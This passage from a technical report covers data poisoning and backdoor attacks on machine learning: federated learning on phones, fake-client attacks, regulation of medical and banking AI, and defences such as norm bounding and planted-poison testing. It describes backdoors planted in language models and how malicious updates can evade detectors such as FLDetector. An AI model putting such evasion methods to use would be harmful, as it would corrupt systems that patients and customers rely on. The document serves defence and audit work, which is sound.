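They consider it realistic for an attacker to corrupt the data on up to 0.1% of phones, or to break into the software of up to 0.01% and send corrupted updates directly. With a billion installations, those limits are one million and 100,000 phones, respectively. They come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of real attacks.

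### How random selection limits an attacker

If the server picks 1,000 phones at random each round, an attacker who controls 0.1% of all phones will have an average of one phone per round. An attacker who controls 0.01% will have none in about nine out of ten rounds.

Many attack papers instead assume a fixed number of attackers in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, show what this would take with 100 clients, of which the server picks 10 per round. If the attacker controls m clients, the chance of having at least four in a round is:

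1 − Σ C(m, k) × C(100 − m, 10 − k) / C(100, 10), adding up the terms for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a.

| Compromised clients out of 100 | Chance of at least four in a round |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 25 | 21% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 69 | 99.1% |

The attacker needs to control 69 clients to have four of them picked in at least 99% of rounds. Chen and colleagues give 71, which would be correct if the server could pick the same client twice in one round.

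Another of their examples makes attacks look harder than they are, because it assumes the attacker has only one client. That client has a 0.001% chance of being in five given rounds in a row. An attacker with ten clients needs only one of them in each round, and the chance of that is about 13%.

### Accuracy with realistic numbers of attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on three datasets, which they divided among simulated clients. The table shows the model's accuracy with plain averaging, as given in the paper's introduction.

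| Dataset | Clients | Picked per round | No attack | 0.1% of clients use false data | 0.01% send corrupted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's detailed results for FEMNIST are different, starting from 82.3% and falling by about five percentage points with false data and two with corrupted updates. On the other two datasets, 0.01% is less than one client, so the last column is hard to interpret.

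Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is much more robust than researchers had believed. But they measure robustness by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, and with plain averaging a single corrupted update can ruin the model. Only about three FEMNIST clients sent corrupted updates, so the server would have picked one in about two of the 500 rounds. The model may have reached its highest accuracy before the first attack.

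A real system would select compromised phones more often, because its rounds are larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a server may pick up to 5,000 phones at a time. If 0.01% of phones were compromised, 39% of 5,000-phone rounds would include at least one. The evidence therefore doesn't justify using plain averaging alone.

A smaller drop in accuracy can also go unnoticed for a long time. A company that has never seen its model reach 85% may assume 80% is the best possible accuracy.

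### Norm bounding

Norm bounding is the same kind of size limit as the one for banks, except that the server itself shrinks any update that is too long:

bounded update = u × min(1, τ/‖u‖)

Here u is the update, ‖u‖ is its length, and τ is the limit. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a phone sends an update of +30 for one parameter and −40 for another. The update's length is 50, so the server multiplies both numbers by 0.01 and uses +0.3 and −0.4. The server doesn't change an update shorter than 0.5.

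The limit τ on the size of each update works much better among phones than among banks, because the attacker has a smaller share of the updates. A malicious share s of the updates in a round can move the average by at most 2τs. Over 100 rounds, one malicious bank out of twelve could therefore move the model by nearly 17τ, while an attacker with 0.1% of the phones could move it by about 0.2τ.

In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, untargeted attacks of realistic size reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point with norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending corrupted updates, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points with norm bounding. Small corrupted updates can add up, and over 5,000 rounds they can move the model by about 10τ in total.

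Norm bounding is still the more practical choice. Without an attack, it kept the full 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.2% for the median and 46.9% for Krum. It measures each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 phones. It can also work under secure aggregation, using the same kind of size proofs as for banks.

The choice of τ matters. In a test by Sun and colleagues, 90% of updates from honest devices were shorter than 2 in most rounds. Setting τ to 3 stopped a backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. Setting it to 5 did not stop the backdoor, although also adding a little random noise to the model helped.

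### Capping each client's data

If the server weights each phone's update by its number of records, a phone with more false records can do more damage. Suppose the server picks 49 honest phones with 20 records each and one phone with 20,000 false records. The false records get 95% of the weight. If the server caps each phone's weight at 40 records, they get 4%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues used attackers of about this size on FEMNIST, where the average client has roughly 20 records. When they limited attackers to 100 times the average client's amount of data, false data did negligible harm on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even with 1% of clients compromised. They call the cap a highly effective defence against untargeted data poisoning.

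The server can cap the weight given to each phone's update, but it can't see how many records a phone trains on, so the app has to enforce the limit on records. An attacker who has broken into the app can ignore that limit, so the server also needs norm bounding. A strict cap also means that the model learns less from its most active users.

### Backdoors need fewer phones

As with banks, honest clients' data does little to correct a backdoor that affects rare inputs, whereas an untargeted attack must overcome nearly all of that data. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use wrong labels to plant a backdoor despite leading defences, while similar untargeted attacks fail even against plain averaging. Their reassuring results therefore don't cover backdoors.

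Sun and colleagues tried to make a model read certain people's sevens as ones. They used handwriting from 3,383 people and picked 30 of them for each training round. The backdoor's success depended heavily on the share of compromised clients and dropped when that share was below 1%.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that 50 attackers among the 1,000 participants in one round were enough to plant a backdoor, even when the server limited the size of updates and added noise. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. However, an attacker who controlled 0.1% of all phones would practically never get 50 of them into the same round.

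Norm bounding gave weaker protection in models trained on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time with norm bounding, and adding noise lowered that rate only slightly. A company should test norm bounding on its own keyboard or chatbot model before relying on it.

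### A retest on images, text and tables

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on six datasets, two each of images, text and tables. They used an ideal setting, where all clients had similar data and equally good devices and connections, and a practical one, where clients' data differed, some had slow devices, and some lost their connection before sending an update. The server picked clients at random. Between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious, and they could not enlarge their updates.

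Most papers report how often the trigger works after the last round, which may be an unusually good round for the attacker. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the success rate over the last tenth of training and recorded how much it varied.

In the ideal setting, several attacks worked almost every time on many datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended much more on the data. On Texas100, one of two tabular datasets, one attack remained effective, while three others did much worse. On Purchase100, the other, one attack succeeded at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text. Adding more malicious clients didn't always help the attacker.

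These results are a good reason to distrust success rates measured under ideal conditions, but they don't show how safe a large system is. The simulation had only 100 clients, and even its lowest share of attackers, 1%, was ten times the highest that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. It used only plain averaging, so it didn't test how well norm bounding works. The published results cover only backdoors, so they complement the earlier study of untargeted attacks.

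### Fake phones

*MPAF* (2022) points out that an attacker can use free software to imitate many phones on one computer and fully control these fake phones. The attacker may therefore not need to hack real users' phones.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of using fake clients with the cost of compromising real ones. It assumes that a hacked device costs $1 and that only one in 100 hacked devices has the right app and real data. The table shows untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker controlled about 10% of roughly 1,000 clients and the server used norm bounding.

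| Attacker's clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 real, 110 fake | $111 | 49.5% |
| 5 real, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 real | $10,000 | 41.7% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues reached 86.6% accuracy on the same photographs with no attack, also using 1,000 clients. Norm bounding fails when a tenth of the clients are malicious. The fake phones also did much more harm when the attacker had data from a few real ones.

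The attack costs little only when there are few honest clients. An attacker would need 111 million fake phones, costing $111 million, to make up 10% of a system with a billion honest ones. For a health app with 50,000 honest users, the attacker would need about 5,600 fake phones, costing $5,600.

The largest apps are also better protected against fake clients. According to Mozaffari and colleagues, an attacker could not add many to Gboard or Siri, but might be able to in apps built on other companies' software. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that providers keep fake accounts out, and argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning.

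Attestation can keep out fake or modified devices by checking that each phone is genuine and runs unmodified software. A health app could also accept updates only from watches with a registered serial number, or from patients whose identity a clinic has confirmed. For a small app, such checks probably matter more than the choice of aggregation rule.

### Newer attacks that pass robust rules

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes an attack that gets past eight defences, including norm bounding, by using fake clients whose small effects add up over many rounds. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack that also defeats eight defences, using compromised clients that don't communicate with one another. The *XFED* paper explicitly rejects the view that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems.

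The disagreement is largely about how many clients an attacker can control. Mouri and colleagues usually assume 20%, which means 10,000 compromised devices in their test with 50,000 clients. On handwritten digits, controlling 5% of clients was enough to defeat five of the defences, but that is 50 times the highest share the Google study considers realistic. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes 10% as a small share. These attacks are a serious concern for an app that can't keep out fake accounts, but the results don't show that 0.01% of phones could defeat norm bounding.

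The defence that worked best for Mouri and colleagues requires a small, trusted dataset. The server trains on this data and gives less weight to client updates that point in a different direction from its own. The defence worked even when 30% of clients were malicious. A company could collect the data from paid volunteers, but the volunteers would have to resemble its users. In one test, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the trusted data became less balanced.

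### What federated platforms offer

Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms for federated learning, and 11 of them have no defence against poisoning. Of the other three, IBM's platform offers Krum, and those from Alibaba and Flower offer Krum and Bulyan. Six of the 14, including Flower, are listed only as simulation tools. Of the eight meant for real use, six have no defence.

The defences offered are also poorly suited to phones. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 without an attack, Krum nearly halved accuracy, and Bulyan reduced it from 86.6% to 81.1%. Norm bounding, which did not reduce accuracy, is not among the defences offered.

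The list may understate what the platforms can do. Twelve of the 14 support differential privacy, and one common version includes norm bounding, since it limits the size of each client's update before adding noise. The list shows no defence for Google's TensorFlow Federated, although Sun and colleagues used it for their norm-bounding experiments and published the code. A company that uses one of these platforms should check that the limit applies to each client's whole update, because some versions of differential privacy limit only the effect of single records during training on the phone, and an attacker who controls the phone can switch that off.

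## What laws and official guidance require

Few binding laws mention data poisoning by name. The EU's AI Act does, but the relevant duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Most other official texts that discuss poisoning are voluntary. Binding rules for medical devices and banks cover it only through general duties to keep systems and data secure.

### General guidance from security agencies

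NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers poisoning in the most detail. It is mainly useful as a shared vocabulary. Each type of attack has a code, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.023 for backdoors, so a hospital and its supplier can use the codes to agree which attacks a test must cover. The taxonomy has no legal force, and it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or list the evidence an organisation should collect.

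*AI Data Security* (2025) gives more practical advice. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is also voluntary, and CISA only encourages federal bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025).

The agencies recommend a signed database that keeps every earlier version of the data, with each change signed by the person who made it. The organisation should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop the run if the check fails. It should also repeat its tests whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and have suppliers certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data.

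Some of the advice concerns public datasets that are only lists of web links. Anyone who buys an expired web domain can replace the content behind its links, and for one dataset an effective attack could cost as little as $60. If the list also includes a cryptographic fingerprint of each original file, users can detect any replaced files when they download them.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. This may help in some cases, but adding clean text did not weaken the backdoor in the 250-document study. They say gradual change is more likely to be ordinary drift, and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. A team that relied on this rule could miss a backdoor, or a gradual attack like the one in the Italian bank experiment.

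### Medical devices in the United States

Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies to submit cybersecurity information when they seek permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a "cyber device". This is a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The company must have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of software components.

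FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how to meet these duties. It recommends evidence such as a threat model, a risk assessment and security test results, with more evidence where the risk is greater. For example, an unconnected thermometer needs little evidence, but a thermometer used in a safety-critical control system needs much more. The security objectives explicitly cover devices containing AI. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the February 2026 edition was the kind of update the FDA uses for minor changes and clarifications.

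The list of software components covers code but not training data, so it wouldn't help a hospital find out whether its classifier was trained on a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned.

The FDA named data poisoning as a threat in separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, as Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* reports. In the draft, which it marked "Not for Implementation", the FDA recommends that manufacturers record:

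- which clinical sites supplied the data, and when
- how the manufacturer cleaned the data and controlled versions of it
- who labelled the data, and whether they worked independently
- how the manufacturer kept the test data away from the developers

The FDA also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. This would prevent one poisoned archive from corrupting both, but test images from elsewhere wouldn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so testing could still miss the backdoor. The draft describes how a model can learn to associate melanoma with the rulers that appear in clinical images of it. A backdoor trigger works in much the same way, except that an attacker adds it deliberately.

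FDA reviewers already appear to be asking about data poisoning. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in questions about AI security, including poisoning. Some concerned products with a USB port but no internet connection. The firm links the increase to the draft and to AAMI CR515:2025, a technical report on machine learning in medical devices that the FDA has recognised.

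A manufacturer that plans to retrain its model can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, 2025). Because the FDA doesn't review each retraining, and a backdoored model could easily meet a minimum accuracy, the plan should include checks for poisoned data as well as an accuracy requirement.

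These rules mainly bind manufacturers. A hospital that retrains a model for its own patients usually submits nothing to the FDA. Voluntary guidance from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the US government, is meant for hospitals too. In November 2025 the council published summaries of its planned guidance on AI security, which included playbooks for responding to incidents such as model poisoning.

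### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components (model poisoning). The term "model poisoning" has a different meaning in federated learning. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

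The provider's technical documentation must describe where the training data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and the security measures in place. But the Act doesn't specify a test for poisoning or a maximum success rate for an attack. Technical standards are supposed to provide more detail.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The table shows how these duties apply to some of the models discussed so far.

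| Model | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Model that assesses a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| X-ray classifier or dosing software sold as a medical device | Usually | 2 August 2028 |
| Bank fraud detector | No, the Act exempts fraud detection from its credit-scoring category | – |
| Phone keyboard model | No | – |

Fraud detectors are exempt, even though they are particularly exposed to poisoning because they retrain on their own decisions. The rule on feedback would otherwise fit them well. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

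The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the large language models that hospitals adapt. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also carry out adversarial testing. A hospital can use the summary to question a vendor, but it is too general to show whether particular documents are poisoned.

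### Rules for banks

US regulators expect banks to manage the risk of a faulty model like any other risk. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out this approach in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. It recommended an inventory of models, validation by people independent of the developers, continued monitoring, and comparison of predictions with actual outcomes. The 2011 text doesn't mention poisoning. In April 2026, regulators replaced it with a version that keeps the broad approach but excludes generative AI. Neither version has the force of law.

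Comparing a fraud detector's predictions with outcomes is more reliable if the validator has labels from random checks, because the bank's ordinary records list unreported frauds as genuine transactions.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding and has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It doesn't mention data poisoning, but it requires firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents, keep backups and control their suppliers. They must also check the integrity of data they restore after an incident, which would help a bank return to a clean training set.

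But DORA is designed mainly for break-ins, outages and failures at suppliers. It is unclear whether a bank would treat a series of frauds that its model accepted, like those in the Italian experiment, as a technology incident or as ordinary fraud. The fraud team may also not think to tell the people who train the model.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all the financial institutions it supervises. The guidelines would have institutions list their AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and control data, testing, security, monitoring and changes throughout its life. Institutions would have 12 months to comply after the final version is issued. These controls would cover fraud detectors, which the EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover.

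### Eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare

Abtahi and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that current rules do not adequately protect patients. They reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and built eight attack scenarios from them.

| Scenario | Confidence | Estimated time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Insider poisons a pneumonia classifier | Medium | 6–12 months |
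| Insider poisons feedback to a clinical language model | Medium | 6–12 months |
| Insider sends false feedback to an operating-room scheduler | Medium | 3–6 months |
| One institution poisons a federated cancer classifier | Medium | Over 1 year |
| Fake patients give scripted medical histories | Low | Over 1 year, or never |
| Insider alters organ transplant records | Low | 3–5 years |
| Insider alters records used for triage in a crisis | Low | Over 1 year |
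| Attacker poisons a supplier's medical foundation model | Medium | Over 1 year |

All eight scenarios are hypothetical. A "medium" rating means studies in related fields support the scenario, and "low" means it is an extrapolation with significant uncertainty. None is rated "high", which requires direct evidence from healthcare.

The detection times are the researchers' judgment, not measurements. The paper's summary gives a common range of 6 to 12 months, while a later passage gives 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that pass their tests. These figures can't show how quickly hospitals would notice a real attack, but they reasonably support keeping old models and training data for more than a year.

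The paper also claims that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough regardless of dataset size. For image classifiers trained on 10,000 to a million images, it cites BadNets, which tested handwritten digits and traffic signs. The 250-document study supports the claim for language models with a rare trigger, but it didn't test images.

In another example, one of 50 institutions contributes 250 poisoned samples along with 20,000 genuine ones. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that statistical checks could not detect the poison because it makes up only 0.025% of the combined data. But it makes up about 1.2% of that institution's own data, and activation clustering worked well in Tamang's X-ray tests when a similar share of the data was poisoned, though the trigger was obvious. Each institution should therefore check its data before combining it with anyone else's.

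The paper's criticism of regulators is partly right. It states that FDA guidance focuses on changes in performance rather than resistance to attack, citing an FDA document from January 2021, but the FDA's 2025 draft already listed data poisoning as a threat. The paper also states that the EU AI Act does not specifically require adversarial testing of medical devices. This is true of the high-risk rules, but Article 15 requires measures against poisoning.

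### Whether privacy law prevents detection

The argument about privacy law rests mainly on the scenario with fake patients. An attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe symptoms from a script. AI note-taking software records what they say, and the hospital later trains models on the notes. The researchers estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, which seems low if it also has to cover medical bills.

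Each visit looks normal, so the hospital would have to compare patients to notice the pattern. An earlier version of *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025) said that privacy laws "might shield attackers from detection". The published version more cautiously describes "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, appears to allow a hospital to search for planted records, as long as it uses no more information than it needs. The law lets a hospital use records without patients' permission for its own "health care operations", which include auditing and detecting fraud and abuse. HIPAA's security rule also requires hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration and to review activity on their systems.

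Comparing records between hospitals is harder. A hospital can generally share identifiable records for another hospital's fraud detection only if both have had a relationship with the patient. However, several hospitals can hire the same contractor to combine and analyse their records, or compare records after removing patients' identities. Removing identities would make it harder to notice that one person had visited several hospitals.

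The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires organisations to protect the integrity of personal data, and recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process it. Public hospitals usually cite their public duties as the legal basis instead. Processing health data requires a further legal ground, such as managing health services or ensuring the safety of care and medical devices. These grounds often depend on national law, so a data check that is lawful in one country may need a different justification in another.

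Abtahi and colleagues also argue that the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated analysis that has legal or similarly significant effects. The relevant rule, Article 22, restricts decisions made solely by automated means. If software flags a note and a member of staff decides to leave it out of a training set, the patient's care doesn't change, so the rule probably doesn't apply. It would be more likely to apply to turning a patient away because software flagged their visits as suspicious.

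Privacy law therefore does little to explain why data goes unchecked within one hospital, but it better explains why data isn't compared across hospitals or countries. In federated learning, secure aggregation can be a bigger obstacle than the law, because it prevents the server from inspecting individual updates even where the law would allow it.

The same tension may arise in the European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health data. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which attackers compromise three to five of the 27 member states training a shared federated model. All the robust aggregation rules described earlier can in principle tolerate five corrupted clients out of 27, although national differences in patients and equipment would weaken that protection. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt detailed measures, and Abtahi and colleagues recommend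 that these include robust aggregation.

### What a team can show an auditor

A hospital or bank can already assemble useful evidence, although no single document proves that a model is free of poison.

| Evidence | Where it helps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed history of the data, checked before each training run | NSA guidance, FDA draft, EU AI Act | False records entered by authorised staff |
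| List of everyone who can influence the data, with the attacks they could carry out | FDA cybersecurity guidance, EU AI Act | Whether the defences work |
| Labels from several people working independently | FDA draft | Poisoned records with correct labels |
| Tests on data from another site | FDA draft | Backdoors whose trigger is absent |
| Supplier's certificate | NSA guidance, EU AI Act | Poison the supplier doesn't know about |
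| Record of a successful return to an older model and dataset | DORA | Poison already in the older copy |

None of these texts sets a standard test in which a team plants harmless poison in a copy of its data and measures how much of the poison its checks find. This is the largest gap, because an auditor would learn more about whether a defence works from such a test than from a policy document that describes it.

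The texts also contain little about how much one person or institution can influence a model. The NSA guidance recommends federated learning to protect privacy and suggests combining it with cryptographic methods, but doesn't recommend robust aggregation. An organisation that followed this advice could end up with a system in which one corrupted client can control the result and nobody can identify that client.

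Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and EU financial firms must report major technology incidents. But a hospital that finds poisoned images before they harm a patient may have no duty to report them. Abtahi and colleagues recommend a reporting system for suspected attacks on medical AI. Such a system would also help show whether poisoning is as rare as the lack of public cases suggests.

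## How to choose, test and maintain a defence

No law or official guide prescribes a particular defence for a particular model, so each organisation has to choose its own. The table compares the seven deployments but leaves out access limits, logs and backups, which all seven need.

| Deployment | Data | Who can write to it | Training setting | First defence | Second defence | Main cost | Known failure |
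|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosing, loan pricing | Tables | Staff, branches, contributing sites | One site | Trimming, with review of discarded records | Range and duplicate checks | Lost records of unusual people | Poison that fits the model well |
| Medical image classifier | Images and labels | Archive staff, data suppliers | One site | Activation clustering | Voting among models trained on separate images | Review time, lower accuracy | Poison that fills half a class |
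| Medical language model | Web text, notes, feedback | Anyone with a website, clinicians, model publishers | Mostly at the vendor | Verified download from the original developer | Comparison with a saved copy on patient notes | Clinicians' time | Backdoor whose trigger no test contains |
| Bank fraud detector | Payments labelled by the bank's own decisions | Customers and fraudsters | One bank, frequent retraining | Delay before using unconfirmed payments | Training on artificial frauds | False alarms, slower learning | Fraud that nobody reports |
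| Hospital federation | Visible updates | Each hospital | A handful of clients | Centred clipping with equal weights | Accuracy checks at each hospital | Server sees every update | Half the hospitals corrupted |
| Bank federation | Hidden updates | Each bank | About a dozen clients | Size limit with proofs | Signed commitments that an auditor can open | Computing time | Slow backdoor on rare payments |
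| Phones and watches | Updates | Any real or fake device | Thousands to billions of clients | Norm bounding | Attestation | Loss of users with unsupported devices | Backdoors on rare inputs |

For a small app that can't keep out fake devices, attestation should come first.

A second defence should catch attacks that the first one misses. A lender that already uses trimming gains little from adding another outlier detector, because poison that resembles genuine loans can get past both. Searching for duplicate rows at least catches a different attack.

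### Eight steps, in order

1. List everyone who can influence what the model learns.
2. Restrict their access and log every change.
3. Keep signed snapshots of the data and the model.
4. Build a trusted test set.
5. Choose defences that fit the data and the training setting.
6. Test them by planting harmless poison in a copy of the system.
7. Monitor the data and the model after each retraining.
8. Rehearse recovery.

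The list in step 1 should include how many records each person or system can change, whether they can also set the labels, and who would notice a change. These details determine what to test later. For example, if one archive clerk can relabel 200 X-rays a month without review, the team should test how 200 false labels would affect the model.

An organisation should also log requests to delete data and test the model again after a large batch of them. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a backdoor that has little effect after training but becomes steadily more effective as the organisation removes the influence of certain records from the model.

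For step 2, the person who adds a record shouldn't also be able to approve its label, and a second person should have to approve any bulk change.

A snapshot should include the data, training code, settings and resulting model, so that the team can rebuild the model later. The team should keep several old snapshots in case the latest is already poisoned. The NSA guidance recommends digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers.

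The people who build the test set should have no write access to the training data. They should take cases from another site or period where possible, have two people confirm each label, and include enough unusual patients or borrowers to show whether a defence harms them. Twenty patients with a rare condition are too few for a precise result, since each error changes the group's measured accuracy by five percentage points.

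### What a small hospital or lender can do

| Task | Without specialists | With a specialist team |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Remove unused accounts, require approval for bulk changes | Test whether an intruder could bypass the controls |
| Snapshots | Keep dated offline copies and a fingerprint of each file | Run a signed database and exactly repeatable training |
| Test set | Have two experienced staff label a few hundred cases | Design cases for particular attacks |
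| Detection | Count records and labels by source, look for duplicates and impossible values | Use clustering, artificial frauds or certificates |
| Federated learning | Ask which aggregation rule the group uses and who can trace a bad update | Build robust aggregation or size proofs |
| Testing | Plant marked records and count how many the checks find | Design poison to evade the checks |
| Recovery | Switch back to an old model and time it | Find the source, retrain and verify the result |

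A small organisation that buys its model can ask the supplier for the results of planted-poison tests and for a contractual right to return to an earlier version. If it trains its own, a good reason to choose a simple model is that it is easier to retrain. A lender that can retrain a linear model in minutes can recover much more easily than one that needs a consultant and a week of computing.

### Why most flagged records are clean

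Suppose a million records include 250 poisoned ones. A detector catches 95% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the clean records.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 238 | 49,988 | 50,226 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 949,762 | 949,774 |

The detector raises about 50,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged record in 210 is poisoned. The general formula is:

precision = c × p / (c × p + w × (1 − p))

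Here c is the share of poison the detector catches, w is the share of clean records it wrongly flags, and p is the poisoning rate. When p is 0.025%, precision is 0.47%. If the supplier had tested the same detector on data with 10% poison, precision would have been 68%.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) therefore warns against assuming that a detector's precision on one dataset will hold on another. An organisation should ask for c and w and use them to calculate the precision for its own data. *PhreshPhish* (2025) measured the same effect in four phishing-website detectors, which all did worse as phishing sites became rarer in the test data.

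At two minutes per record, one person would need about 1,670 hours, most of a working year, to review everything the detector flags, and might soon start approving records without looking closely.

The organisation could discard all the flagged records without reviewing them. This would leave only 12 poisoned records, far fewer than the 100 documents that failed to plant a reliable backdoor in the language-model experiments. But it would throw out almost 50,000 clean records, which might include the records of most patients with a rare disease.

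A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first but independent errors, both would flag about 226 poisoned and 2,500 clean records, so one in 12 of the records flagged by both would be poisoned. Two detectors that look for the same kind of oddity would do much worse.

It may be better to review sources before individual records. If all 250 poisoned records came from one clinic that supplied 1,000 records, the detector would flag about 275 of that clinic's records. It would flag about 50 from a clean clinic of the same size, and that count would rarely exceed 70 by chance. Staff could then investigate one clinic instead of reading 50,000 records. This approach fails if the attacker spreads the poison across many sources, and a clinic with unusual patients may have a high count even if none of its records are poisoned.

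### Planting harmless poison

An organisation can measure how well its checks work by poisoning a copy of its own system:

1. Copy the data and the training software to a separate environment that can't send anything to the live model.
2. Have someone outside the data team alter a known number of records and keep a secret list of them.
3. Run the usual checks, and count how many altered records they find and how many clean ones they flag.
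4. Train a model on what is left and see whether it has learned the planted behaviour.
5. Repeat without planted records, to see what the defence costs when nobody attacks.
6. Delete the poisoned data and every model trained on it.

For an X-ray classifier, the tester could add a small grey square to some images and change their labels. For a language model, the tester could add notes that recommend an invented drug to its training data. Neither change can harm a patient as long as the test model stays in the separate environment.

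Planting more records gives a more precise estimate of the checks' detection rate. If the checks find 19 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 75% to almost 100%. If they find 190 out of 200, the range is about 91% to 97%.

The poisoning rate should also be one that the listed writers could achieve. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested methods for finding backdoored models at a low poisoning rate. The methods' detection rates were much lower than in the papers that introduced them, which had used much higher poisoning rates.

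A specialist team can use a marker that doesn't teach the model any wrong answers. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, added random noise to 1.5% of the training records and kept a copy of the noise. The labels stayed correct and the noise had no significant effect on accuracy, but it left a trace in the model. For each altered record, they calculated:

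I = (g · ξ) / (ε × ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the noise added to the record and ε is its standard deviation. The list g shows how a small change in each input value affects the model's error on the original record. If the model was not trained on the noise, I averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Across 750 altered images, an average of 0.15 would be about four standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of a trace. The team can repeat the test after a recovery exercise to check whether the trace has gone.

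### Giving the tester the details of the defence

A real attacker may know how a defence works, especially if it is a published method or the attacker is an employee. The tester should therefore run a second round using the detection thresholds and the documentation, and make only changes that someone on the list of writers could make. If the checks find 95% of the planted records in the first round and 20% in the second, the defence depends heavily on secrecy.

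*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test on FLDetector, a defence for federated learning. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates are too far from the prediction. The researchers designed malicious updates that stayed close to the prediction. In 32 tests, with 5% to 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector caught every malicious client in only two and missed all of them in 20. In one test it also removed 62% of the honest clients.

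### Six errors in testing federated defences

Khan and colleagues also reviewed 50 papers on federated defences and found six common errors in how researchers test them.

| Error | How common | Better practice |
|---|---|---|
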